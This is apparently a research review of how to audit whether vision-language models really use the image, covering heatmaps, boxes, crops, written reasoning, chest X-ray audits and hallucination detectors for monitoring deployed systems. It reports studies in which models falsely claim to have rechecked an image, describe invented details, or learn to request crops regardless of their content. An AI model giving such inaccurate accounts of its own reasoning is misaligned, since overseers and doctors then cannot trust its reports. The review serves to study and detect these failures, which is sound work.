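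*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a model answers from prior knowledge instead of the image, such as calling a blue banana "yellow". In ten models, probes could recover the visible colour from early layers about equally well whether the model later favoured the right or the wrong colour. In nine models, the researchers also ran recoloured images and replaced the hidden states at every position with those from the ordinary image. This changed 60% to 84% of outputs from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the state at the answer position changed at most 1%, while replacing only the states at the image tokens had most of the full effect. This is direct evidence that the colour answers depend on the image tokens, but not that they depend on the banana's tokens in particular.

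Whether a model relies on the image or on prior knowledge seems to depend on the property. Li, Li and colleagues told six models either to consider only the image or to ignore it. Before extra training, the models relied more on the image for colour and size, and more on prior knowledge for counts, weights, places and times. An auditor who finds that a model correctly reports a blue strawberry therefore can't assume that it will also count a dog's legs from the image. The models followed both instructions for the same image in only 14.7% of cases. Random choices would succeed in 25%, but a model that disregards the instruction never does, because it always fails one of the two.

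## Asking the model to point or to explain what it saw

Many current models can report where the evidence for an answer lies by outputting a point, a box or a mask that marks individual pixels. Some can crop the image and process the enlarged crop before answering, and reasoning models describe the image in words as they work. An auditor can easily get such evidence, often even from commercial models, but it is also model output and needs testing just as the answer does.

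### Scoring a point, box or mask

A point counts as correct if it falls inside the annotated region. For boxes, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

Suppose the annotated box around a racket is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 75 × 60 = 4,500 pixels and together cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,500 = 7,500, so the IoU is 4,500 / 7,500 = 0.6. The model's box counts as correct on a benchmark with a threshold of 0.5 but not on one with a threshold of 0.7. If both boxes were only 40 pixels wide, the same 25-pixel error would give an IoU of 0.23. The same formula works for masks, using the marked pixels.

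A correct box need not mark the pixels that produced the answer, as the court-detecting model illustrates. The box can influence the answer only if the model writes it first, and even then the rest of the image can influence the answer too. An auditor can test the box in the same way as a bright region in a heatmap, by hiding its contents and asking the question again.

### Benchmarks that ask for the answer and its region

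Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VISTAQA*, ask for a written answer and a mask of the evidence. Their benchmark has 1,157 questions, of which 314 concern something that doesn't exist in the image. For those, the model should point out the problem and leave the mask empty. The joint score for one question is

score = √(max(a, 0.1) × max(m, 0.1))

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is the IoU of the masks, lowered for missing or extra ones. A correct answer with a perfect mask scores 1, a correct answer with a useless mask 0.32, and a wrong answer with a useless mask 0.10. The table gives averages, multiplied by 100.

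| System | Correct answers | Masks | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Thinking with SAM3 | 61.0 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with SAM3 | 53.2 | 39.9 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3 with SAM3 | 62.3 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| VRT-RL | 36.3 | 24.3 | 29.0 |

The joint score is 15.5 points below answer accuracy for GPT-5.4-Thinking and 22.7 points below it for Gemini 3. Nasr Azadani and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that correct answers and accurate masks often occur on different questions, but poor masks alone explain much of the gap. If 42% of GPT-5.4-Thinking's masks were perfect, the rest were useless, and every perfect mask came with a correct answer, the joint score would still be only 52.

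The joint score also doesn't measure how often a system gets both parts of a question right. The paper reports that only for the 314 questions about nonexistent things. On these, the 14 systems recognised the problem in 21.0% of their combined responses, and both recognised it and left the mask empty in 14.7%. In another 21.8%, they left the mask empty but gave a wrong answer.

For the first three systems in the table, the answering model wrote a text description, and SAM3, a separate segmentation model, drew the masks from it. The masks show whether the answering model can name its evidence in words that SAM3 can use, but they can't show which pixels the answer came from.

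In *GAVEL* (Grounded Caption Error Verification and Localization), Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) give a model an image and a sentence about it, and ask it to explain any error in the sentence and draw a box around the relevant region. The test set has 5,606 sentences, with reference explanations and boxes supplied by human annotators.

GPT-5 scored 70 out of 100 for its explanations, but only 17.4% of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the box and the explanation were both right, but that figure can't exceed 17.4% at this threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, GPT-5 got 34.1% of the boxes right, more than any other untrained model in the comparison. At 0.7, it got 6.5%, compared with 16.4% for Qwen3-VL-30B. GPT-5 therefore often finds roughly the right area but draws the box imprecisely, so some of its low score probably reflects poor skill with coordinates.

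Training on GAVEL's examples raised one model's box accuracy at 0.5 from 12.1% to 30.2%, but its explanation score rose only from 54 to 58, so explaining an error and boxing it seem to be largely separate skills. The models also differ in how often they find fault with a correct sentence. On sentences without an error, GPT-5 scored 58 and the much smaller InternVL3.5-8B scored 82, although InternVL was far worse at explaining errors.

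### Crops that the model chooses

A crop seems to be better evidence than a box because the model receives the enlarged region before it answers. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested whether the content of the crops matters. Each time a model requested a crop, they returned one of the same shape from a random place in the image. These are the accuracies on V*:

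| Model | No crops | Requested crops | Random crops | Runs that reached the crop limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes scored 83.3% without crops, so neither the requested crops nor the random ones made a real difference to its score. Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3 clearly respond to what a crop contains, but their scores with random crops exaggerate how much they need the right crop. They often noted the mismatch in their reasoning, and they kept requesting crops until they reached the limit without answering. When Wang, Peng and colleagues forced an answer at that point, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below normal.

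They also measured the effect of single crops on multiple-choice questions. A model's lead is the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one, and

gain = lead after the requested crop − lead after a random crop

If the lead is 0.80 after the requested crop and 0.35 after a random one, the gain is 0.45. For DeepEyes, 81% of crops had a gain within 0.01 of zero. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain averaged 0.55 when the model was still uncertain and about zero when its lead already exceeded 0.95, as it did for 64% of its crops.

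If a crop has no effect on the answer, that doesn't prove the region was irrelevant, because the model also has the full image. It may have used the racket's pixels there to reach its answer before requesting a close-up.

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that replacing the image crops used by DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner with wrong regions hardly changed accuracy, while planting mistakes in the written reasoning changed it much more. They attribute this to training that rewards a model for using crops whether or not the crops show anything relevant.

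### Right answers with invented details

Written reasoning makes claims about the image that an auditor can check one by one. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, had a judging model split each chain of reasoning into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. The judge then decided whether each perception step matched the image. Their measure is

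unfaithful perception rate = perception steps that don't match the image / all perception steps

Researchers found correct answers that followed invented details, and wrong answers that followed accurate descriptions. On MMVP, a benchmark of difficult visual details, 8.4% of the perception steps by the 7B model ThinkLite-VL did not match the image, and 35.0% of its answers were correct. The researchers then used a second model to detect bad steps and had ThinkLite-VL rewrite them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, the error rate in perception steps fell to 1.7% and answer accuracy rose to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the error rate fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so better descriptions don't reliably lead to better answers.

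Uppaal and colleagues call this property visual faithfulness, but it differs from the faithfulness of a heatmap. A step passes if it is true of the image, whether or not it influenced the answer. The court-detecting model could pass by writing "the player is holding a racket".

*SPD-Faith Bench* makes invented details easier to identify by using 3,000 pairs of photographs with known differences, such as a recoloured or missing object. When a pair has several differences, the model first reports how many there are, then describes that many. GLM-4.5V, the best of 12 models, scored 92.5 for detecting differences, but only 58.3% of the differences it described were real. GPT-4o scored 82.0 for detection, and 39.3% of the differences it described were real.

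The paper overstates this gap by calling it "seeing but lying". Detecting that two pictures differ is easier than identifying the change, and a model that counts too many differences must make some up to fill its list. The detection score is also unclear. The main text defines it as success at detecting any difference, while the appendix gives a count-based formula that is incompatible with the published scores.

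A simpler test is to ask the model whether two pictures are the same and, separately, whether they are different. GPT-4o answered "yes" to both questions for 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B contradicted itself on 23.0% of easy pairs and only 12.2% of hard ones, but the rate was lower on hard pairs only because it called 90.1% of them identical. Consistency alone is therefore poor evidence that a model used the images.

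### How reliable are the judges?

Most of these scores depend on another model's judgment. Model judges do well when they compare an answer with a reference. In VISTAQA, Qwen2.5-14B's judgments of 250 answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 with human judgments, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether a sentence fits an image is harder. The judgments of Claude Sonnet 4, the best judge that Uppaal and colleagues tested, had a correlation of 0.93 with human annotations of which steps describe the image, but only 0.69 with annotations of whether those descriptions are accurate.

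Such a judge can be useful for averages even if many of its flags are false alarms. Suppose 8% of perception steps are wrong, and the judge flags 80% of these and 5% of the correct steps. It then flags 6.4% + 4.6% = 11.0% of all steps, and about two in five flags are mistaken.

Related judge models can also share mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected bad steps with an F1 of 97.8%, but the labels came from Claude Sonnet 4 instead of people. GPT-5 graded its own explanations in GAVEL, and GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the models tested in *SPD-Faith Bench*.

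One answer to this criticism is to check claims with different tools and test those tools on deliberate errors. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used object detectors, trackers and action recognisers to check claims about videos and navigation tasks. The tools' labels matched human judgments on 86% of 120 steps, and three different kinds of verifier ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.96). When the researchers falsified the reasoning, for example by changing "left" to "right", the share of supported claims fell by 26 to 41 percentage points, which shows that the verifier responds to content and not just to fluent writing. These results support using the verifier to compare models more than to judge single steps.

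### Does grounded reasoning predict generalisation?

Rahman and colleagues go further and propose a "behavioral law" that models with better-supported steps keep more of their accuracy in unfamiliar settings, such as new houses or new combinations of objects. They report a correlation of 0.83 over 24 data points, but the points come from eight models, each tested on three benchmarks, so they are not independent.

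Ordinary accuracy could also explain why some models lose less accuracy than others, because it ranks the eight models in the same order as grounding does on all three benchmarks. In the published figures for STAR, a set of questions about short videos, a smaller loss of accuracy has a correlation of 0.99 with grounding and 0.98 with ordinary accuracy.

The paper reports that grounding still predicts how many points a model loses in the unfamiliar setting after controlling for accuracy. It also reports that when two models are about equally accurate, the better-grounded one always loses less, but its table contradicts this. On STAR, InternVL2-7B was slightly more accurate than Video-LLaVA and had more supported claims (63.8% against 62.1%), yet it lost 8.9 points and Video-LLaVA lost 8.6. Better grounding may well help models generalise, but a comparison of eight models that differ in general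 ability can't establish that.

### Swapping the figure during the reasoning

A test that scores only final answers avoids most of the trouble with judges. Shi, Yang and colleagues used one to investigate sentences such as "Wait, let me check the image again" in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026). They made 800 pairs of similar figures. The same question has a different answer for each figure in a pair. A model first reasoned about one figure. The researchers then replaced it with the other, kept the reasoning, added a sentence about checking the image, and let the model continue. A model that used the new figure could correct its answer.

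All 15 open models lost 18 to 60 percentage points of accuracy. In a second version, the request to look again came from the user in a new turn.

| Model | Without a swap | Swap, then the model's own "check" | Swap, then the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
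| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The models could read the new figure, since the user's request restored most of the lost accuracy. The inserted sentence does not explain the failure either, because accuracy was also low, at 35.3%, when Shi and colleagues swapped the figure at a point where the largest Thinking model had written such a sentence itself. Keeping more of the earlier reasoning made the results worse. Doubling the attention weights on image tokens raised the 8B Thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%.

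The experiment shows that a model's claim to have rechecked an image can be false, so an auditor who reads "I checked the image again" shouldn't count it as a second observation. It doesn't show that the original answers were ungrounded. A model may have read the first figure correctly and then relied on its own notes, which would normally be reasonable.

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models write fewer such remarks about the image as their reasoning goes on, while remarks about their own logic are most common in the middle. When the researchers hid essential details behind a mosaic, the models expressed more doubt about what the image showed but still rarely declined to answer.

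## Audits of heatmaps on chest X-rays

Chest X-rays allow a closer comparison of these checks than everyday photographs do, because radiologists have marked the signs of disease in several public collections and researchers have run different tests on the same models. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, heatmaps could also help doctors see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do. A plausible but unfaithful heatmap could therefore lead a doctor to trust a wrong diagnosis.

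### Heatmaps from X-ray classifiers

Doubts about these heatmaps are older than vision-language models. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight heatmap methods on image classifiers for pneumonia and pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). As a baseline, they used the average of all the marked regions in their training and validation data as the heatmap for every patient. For pneumonia, this average scored 0.465 on a scale where 1 is perfect, better than seven of the eight methods. Only XRAI beat it, at 0.519, but XRAI's maps changed too little when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. A heatmap can seem accurate just because a disease usually appears in the same part of the chest.

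Eye-tracking data have the same problem. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), one radiologist's gaze predicted another's with an AUC of 0.790. The AUC fell to 0.558 when the study controlled for where radiologists generally look on chest X-rays.

According to Harvard Medical School, a 2022 study compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten conditions, and the heatmaps consistently located disease less accurately than the radiologists did. The study's outlines of diseased areas became CheXlocalize, now a common test set. But these comparisons mostly measure plausibility, meaning how closely heatmaps match the areas radiologists mark.

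### Three tests of the same heatmaps

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) added a test of faithfulness and applied it to five vision-language models: Google's medical model MedGemma-4B, two versions of it fine-tuned to answer reworded questions consistently, the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B.

Their first test used 637 questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays, with radiologists' boxes around the findings. They averaged the attention from the last text token over heads and layers 10 to 20, and kept the 10% of patches with the most attention. They then compared the true box with a shifted box, a random box far away and a box of random size. For the original MedGemma, coverage was 3.7% for the true box, 4.2% for the shifted box, 5.2% for the distant box and 4.8% for the box of random size. Attention sinks near the edge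 of the image may explain why the distant boxes scored highest, since they are more likely to lie there.

The second test measured how much of a heatmap's total brightness fell inside the outlines on 643 CheXlocalize cases. No method put more than 22% of its brightness there. Attention multiplied by its gradient did best on the pointing game, with a peak inside the outline in up to 51% of cases. The brightest patch of Qwen3-VL's raw attention never fell inside an outline. Zhang and colleagues had found the same for this model on V* before they removed its attention sinks, so removing them here might have improved the result.

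In the third test, an occlusion test, the researchers hid each cell of a 16 × 16 grid in turn and recorded how far the model's margin in favour of its answer fell. The 256 values form a map of causal importance, and the researchers used rank correlation to compare it with the attention map. The last two columns below give the share of each map's mass inside the radiologist's box.

| Model, on PadChest | Correlation of attention with causal importance | Causal mass in box | Attention in box |
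|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (8 × 8 grid) | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

MedGemma's answers depended on the marked region more than its attention suggested, while Qwen3-VL's answers depended on it less than its attention suggested. An auditor who looked only at attention would therefore underestimate MedGemma's grounding and overestimate Qwen3-VL's.

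Other heatmaps did no better for MedGemma. Correlations with the absolute size of the effect were between −0.18 and −0.28 for rollout, gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients. They were close to zero for RISE and Winsor-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM.

The negative signs deserve less weight than the lack of a positive relationship. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were between +0.05 and +0.06. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that the sign depends on the dataset and take this as a further reason to distrust the maps. They also note that a 16 × 16 grid can miss small lesions, and that they used a coarser grid for Qwen3-VL to save memory. They hid cells with mid-grey, and the other fills they tried didn't produce a positive correlation either. They don't discuss redundancy as a limit, although fluid that covers ten cells remains visible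 when one is hidden.

### What the controls establish

Sadanandan and Behzadan included two ordinary image classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, as positive controls. The classifiers' Grad-CAM maps matched the true CheXlocalize outlines better than shuffled outlines on every measure (p < 0.0001). This shows that the outlines and measures can be used to recognize a heatmap that marks disease.

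The controls also show that the 22% ceiling is not a sign of failure, since one classifier passed with only 20.9% of its heatmap mass inside the outlines. Its pointing-game score was 12.5 points higher with true outlines than with shuffled ones. The gap was 17.1 points for gradient-weighted attention in one MedGemma version, which contradicts the paper's statement that both classifiers had larger gaps than the vision-language models. The outline test clearly counts against rollout, Winsor-CAM, LLaVA-RAD and Qwen3-VL, but not against MedGemma's better heatmaps, which located disease about as well as the control.

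The classifier's advantage was also small when the researchers revealed the image in order of importance. DenseNet's insertion score was 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. This 0.024 gap is statistically reliable, but the paper calls the vision-language models' gaps small because none exceeded 0.024.

The most important test, the one with hidden cells, has no such control. The paper reports no correlation between heatmaps and hidden cells for either classifier, so we don't know how high the correlation would be for a faithful heatmap. This test is still the best evidence against MedGemma's attention maps, because random noise in the causal map would pull the correlation toward zero and could not make it consistently negative.

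CheXagent, a vision-language model specialised in chest X-rays, offers a partial control. The researchers could not read its attention, so they hid the region a radiologist had boxed and compared this with hiding a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the boxed region lowered the margin by 0.568 more than hiding the random one with a grey fill, and by 0.692 more with a blur. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. Hiding a region can therefore reveal grounding in a vision-language model, but a model that shows grounding on one hospital's images may not show it on another's.

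Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that CheXagent is grounded only where the annotation style matches what it learned. The collections also differ in their findings and questions, so annotation style is only one possible reason. Sadanandan and Behzadan leave open whether models built to mark regions do better. One such model, RadGrounder, from *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026), can write box coordinates as part of a radiology report.

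### Questions that don't need the X-ray

LLaVA-RAD was the only model whose attention correlated positively with causal importance on PadChest. But it gave the same answer without the X-ray in 99.1% of cases, so the X-ray had hardly any effect for its attention to match. The correlation compares the attention map with the causal importance map and doesn't measure whether the image affected the answer.

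The PadChest questions make such behaviour easy. An earlier paper, *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), used 861 of them, of which 81% had the answer "yes". The original MedGemma answered 42.3% correctly with the X-rays. The published counts imply that it would have answered about 98% correctly without them. Removing the X-rays changed 492 answers, of which only about six had been right, and changing a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right. MedGemma could therefore answer nearly all the questions from their wording alone, much like the text-only model that beat radiologists on another X-ray benchmark.

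MedGemma thus used the PadChest images, but they mostly led it to the wrong answer. This makes the first test in *Attention Without Grounding* harder to interpret. All 637 boxes in that test mark findings that are present, and if the answers were the same in both papers, the original MedGemma got at least 273 of them wrong. There is no obvious reason to expect a model that misses an enlarged heart to attend to it, so the box is a poor standard for those heatmaps. The comparison with hidden cells avoids this problem, because a faithful heatmap should also show what drove a wrong answer.

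Fine-tuning for consistency made reliance on text more common. On 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR, the original MedGemma changed its answer when at least one rewording was used for 42.9% of questions, and the fully fine-tuned version did so for 4.1%. But the share of answers that stayed the same both across rewordings and without the image rose from 25.5% to 78.6%. Larger models can also rely on text. In *PSF-Med* (2026), MedGemma-27B gave the same answer without the image in 84% to 89% of cases, depending on the type of question.

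### Editing the disease out of the image

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, avoid both problems by first finding cases in which the marked region determined a correct answer. They turned annotations from three collections (ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR) into questions such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?", where cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart. They then put each question through three steps:

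1. The model must answer correctly. Since all the findings are present, the correct answer is always "yes".
2. RadEdit, an image editor for X-rays, repaints the marked region without the finding. The model must change its answer.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the marked region, in two versions. The model must keep its answer both times.

The second step shows that the region was necessary for the answer. The third rules out models that change their answer after any edit. Together, these steps are a stronger test than hiding the region with a grey box, because the edited image still looks like an X-ray.

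MedGround-Bench consists of the cases that passed all three steps, with 1,880 direct answers and 2,060 answers given after written reasoning, from six models. Only about one in ten correct direct answers passed. Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but 3% of the questions passed all three steps.

An answer that fails the edit tests may still be grounded, because RadEdit may leave traces of the disease or the evidence may extend beyond the box. For example, Xiong and colleagues mention cardiomegaly, which doctors judge by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest.

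The pass rate also depended on the dataset. For MedGemma-4B, 34% of correct direct answers passed on ImaGenome, 13% on PadChest-GR and 10% on VinDr-CXR. CheXagent's results were also uneven, although it did well on VinDr-CXR. Box size may explain some of MedGemma's variation, because ImaGenome's boxes are much larger and repainting a larger area removes more evidence.

### Eleven methods and MedFocus

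Xiong and colleagues asked whether heatmaps could find the verified regions. They turned each map into boxes and measured the overlap by IoU, averaged over the six models. These are the results for direct answers:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 5.7% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Box written by the model | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
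| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| Best attention head | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| RISE | 19.2% | 10.1% | 16.8% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5% | 7.4% | 18.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Region named by the model, outlined by MedSAM | 37.6% | 8.3% | 21.8% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

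None of the eleven existing methods was consistently faithful. Gradient-weighted attention looks best on ImaGenome, but it was probably marking nearly the whole image, since its boxes contained almost all of the verified regions and much else. Its average over all cases was about 26%. The standard procedure put the other methods at a disadvantage by keeping only the brightest tenth of each map. When the researchers tuned this threshold for the best attention head, integrated gradients and occlusion, those methods' averages rose to 25–26%, no better than marking almost everything.

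Xiong and colleagues propose MedFocus, a method that hides whole anatomical regions instead of small squares. To find these regions, it starts from a normal X-ray with outlines of 11 structures, such as the heart and each lung. It calculates how to shift the brightness of that image to match the patient's X-ray with as little movement as possible, allowing some brightness to appear or vanish because disease changes the tissue. It uses the result to transfer the outlines to the patient's X-ray, and the segmentation model MedSAM refines them.

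MedFocus then blacks out a box around each structure, and around four pairs such as both lungs, and computes

Δ = Σ max(0, log p(word | original) − log p(word | region hidden))

over the words of the model's original answer. The region with the largest Δ becomes the explanation. If hiding the heart lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.30, Δ is log 3, or about 1.10. If no region lowers the probability of the answer below 75% of its original value, MedFocus marks the whole image.

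MedFocus had an average IoU of 37.9%, well above that of the tuned alternatives, and took 1.65 seconds per case, compared with 2.64 for occlusion. But its list of structures comes from ImaGenome, which probably helps on that dataset. On VinDr-CXR, where the marked regions are much smaller, it beat occlusion by only 1.3 points. MedFocus can point to the lung that contains a nodule, but not to the nodule itself.

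Blacking out the chosen region reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, compared with 0.57 for a region of the same size elsewhere. This confirms that the model's answer depends on which region is blacked out, but some gap is expected because the method picks the most damaging of 15 options and the control is a single region.

### Where the audits agree

Both audits tested MedGemma-4B and found that its attention is not a reliable guide to what drives its answers. Attention rollout ranked near the bottom in both. Xiong and colleagues used annotated cases to choose the best attention head for each model, but even that head missed most of the verified evidence.

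The designs have complementary weaknesses. Sadanandan and Behzadan include wrong and ungrounded answers, as a doctor would encounter them, but their box scores can't distinguish a bad heatmap from a model that ignored the disease. Xiong and colleagues can make that distinction, but only for the small share of answers that pass their filter. Their results also show that hiding one cell at a time, which is how Sadanandan and Behzadan measured causal importance, misses much of the real evidence. On ImaGenome, a similar occlusion map had the highest precision of the eleven methods, at 60%, but covered only 37% of the verified region.

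Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran a third audit, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, without heatmaps. They hid either the region that radiologists had marked or a region of the same size in a comparable position, usually on the other side of the chest. In a separate test, they swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed.

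| System | Marked region hidden | Comparable region hidden | Opposite X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 48.4% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% | 59.5% |

In all four systems, hiding the marked region affected answers more than hiding the comparable one, so some answers depend on the right place. RAD-DINO's results are a reason to interpret the low numbers cautiously. It scores each finding from the image alone and responded most to the opposite X-ray, yet hiding the marked region rarely changed its answer. It may use evidence spread across the chest, or the rest of the image may be enough for it to answer.

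That explanation doesn't apply to the vision-language models' results in the last column. About half of their correct answers stayed the same when the X-ray required the opposite answer, and another model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question regardless of the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The models' confidence doesn't help a doctor identify the grounded answers, because it was no higher when a correct answer depended on the marked region.

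## Using the checks to oversee deployed systems

Researchers who audited X-ray models had annotated images, plenty of time and, in most cases, access to the models' internals. People who oversee a deployed system usually lack at least one of these. An auditor wants to know before release how often a model's answers depend on the right region. A monitor has to check every answer as it comes and flag the doubtful ones. A doctor has to decide whether to believe a single answer.

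Access to the model limits the choice of checks as much as the purpose does. The table shows how many extra model runs each check needs per answer.

| Check | Access needed | Extra runs | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again without the image | Text | 1 | Audits |
| Editing the relevant region, then a comparable one | Text | 2 | Audits |
| AnswerMap | Token probabilities | 16 | Audits, or finding a region for a person to check |
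| RISE | Token probabilities | 4,000 or more | Audits of a few cases |
| Probe or attention score | Hidden states or attention weights | None | Flagging answers |
| Comparing ten sampled answers | Text | 9 | Flagging answers |

### Auditing a model before release

An audit can rely mostly on the first two checks. Each question needs one run with the full image, one without it and one for each of the two edits, or 4,000 runs for 1,000 questions. An AnswerMap for every question would add 16,000 runs and RISE at least four million, so heatmaps suit puzzling cases better than the whole set. If editing the relevant region changes 300 of 1,000 correct answers, the true share is probably between 27% and 33%. That estimate applies only to questions and images like those in the audit, as CheXagent's uneven results on two X-ray collections show.

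Comparing heatmap methods takes more computation. Synergistic Faithfulness takes 6K + 2 runs per example, where K is the number of steps in which the test hides more of the input. Ky and colleagues used ten steps, so each example took 62 runs on top of those needed for the heatmap. They warn that this may be too slow for real-time use.

Most researchers who tested attention maps, probes and other internal evidence used open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Ky and colleagues chose this range because such models already have strong language priors but are small enough for thousands of masked runs. They could not include proprietary frontier models because the interfaces hide the raw scores. The heatmap method that works best on a 7B model may not work best on a much larger one. An auditor who gets access to a frontier model's weights should therefore start with a positive control.

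Developers already have that access. Along with POPE or RefCOCO scores, they could publish the share of correct answers that change after an edit to the relevant region and the share that change after a comparable edit elsewhere in the image.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are ungrounded. A detector that catches 90% of the ungrounded answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others raises 45 + 95 = 140 flags. Only 45 of these, or 32%, are right. In general,

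share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of answers that are ungrounded, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The same detector gives very different results as π changes:

| Ungrounded answers per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |

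AUROC is the same in all three rows because it doesn't depend on how common ungrounded answers are. With 50 ungrounded answers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 4.7% for half the flags to be correct.

Whether 32% of flags being correct is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. A person who reviews the 140 flagged answers finds 45 of the 50 ungrounded ones by reading only 14% of the total, which is worth the effort. A system that withholds every flagged answer loses 95 grounded answers to stop 45 ungrounded ones.

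Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, use flags to trigger an automatic correction. Their detector reads attention patterns over the words leading up to an object's name. When the risk looks high, the system switches to contrastive decoding, which scores each possible next word twice and combines the results:

(1 + α) × score with the original input − α × score with a distorted input

Here α sets the strength of the correction. A word that scores well even when the image is distorted becomes less likely relative to words that depend on the real image. Applying the correction at every step can damage correct captions and even add hallucinations, so Hu and colleagues want a detector to decide when to use it.

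The detector's training set used CHAIR labels and left out correctly named objects that came after a caption's first hallucination. This removes correct examples from late in the captions, so the detector may have learned to use a word's position, as several earlier detectors do.

### When the data or the model changes

A tuned threshold can fail because errors are rarer in use than in testing. *HalluScan* (2026) tested this with six detection methods on text-only models. Hallucinations appeared in 93% of the answers to its scientific questions and 2.5% of the answers to its commonsense questions. Thresholds tuned where hallucinations were common had an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other questions of that kind, but only 0.06 on the commonsense set. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.96 on the scientific set and 0.05 on the commonsense set, so these F1 scores reflect the base rate more than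 the quality of the detectors.

New data can also make a detector worse at telling good answers from bad ones, whatever the threshold. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a detector for the medical text model BioMistral-7B scored 0.954 on the artificially generated questions it was trained for, 0.737 on other questions from the same collection, and 0.474 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. For images, the detector in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* had an AUROC of 0.732 for objects and 0.664 for relations on AMBER, a benchmark it was not trained on.

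Changing the model causes similar problems. Hu and colleagues' detector had an AUROC above 0.90 on the model it was trained for, but 0.80 and 0.86 in two tests on a different vision-language model. Its false-alarm rate in those tests was about 34%, which would produce 323 false flags instead of 95 in the example with 50 ungrounded answers.

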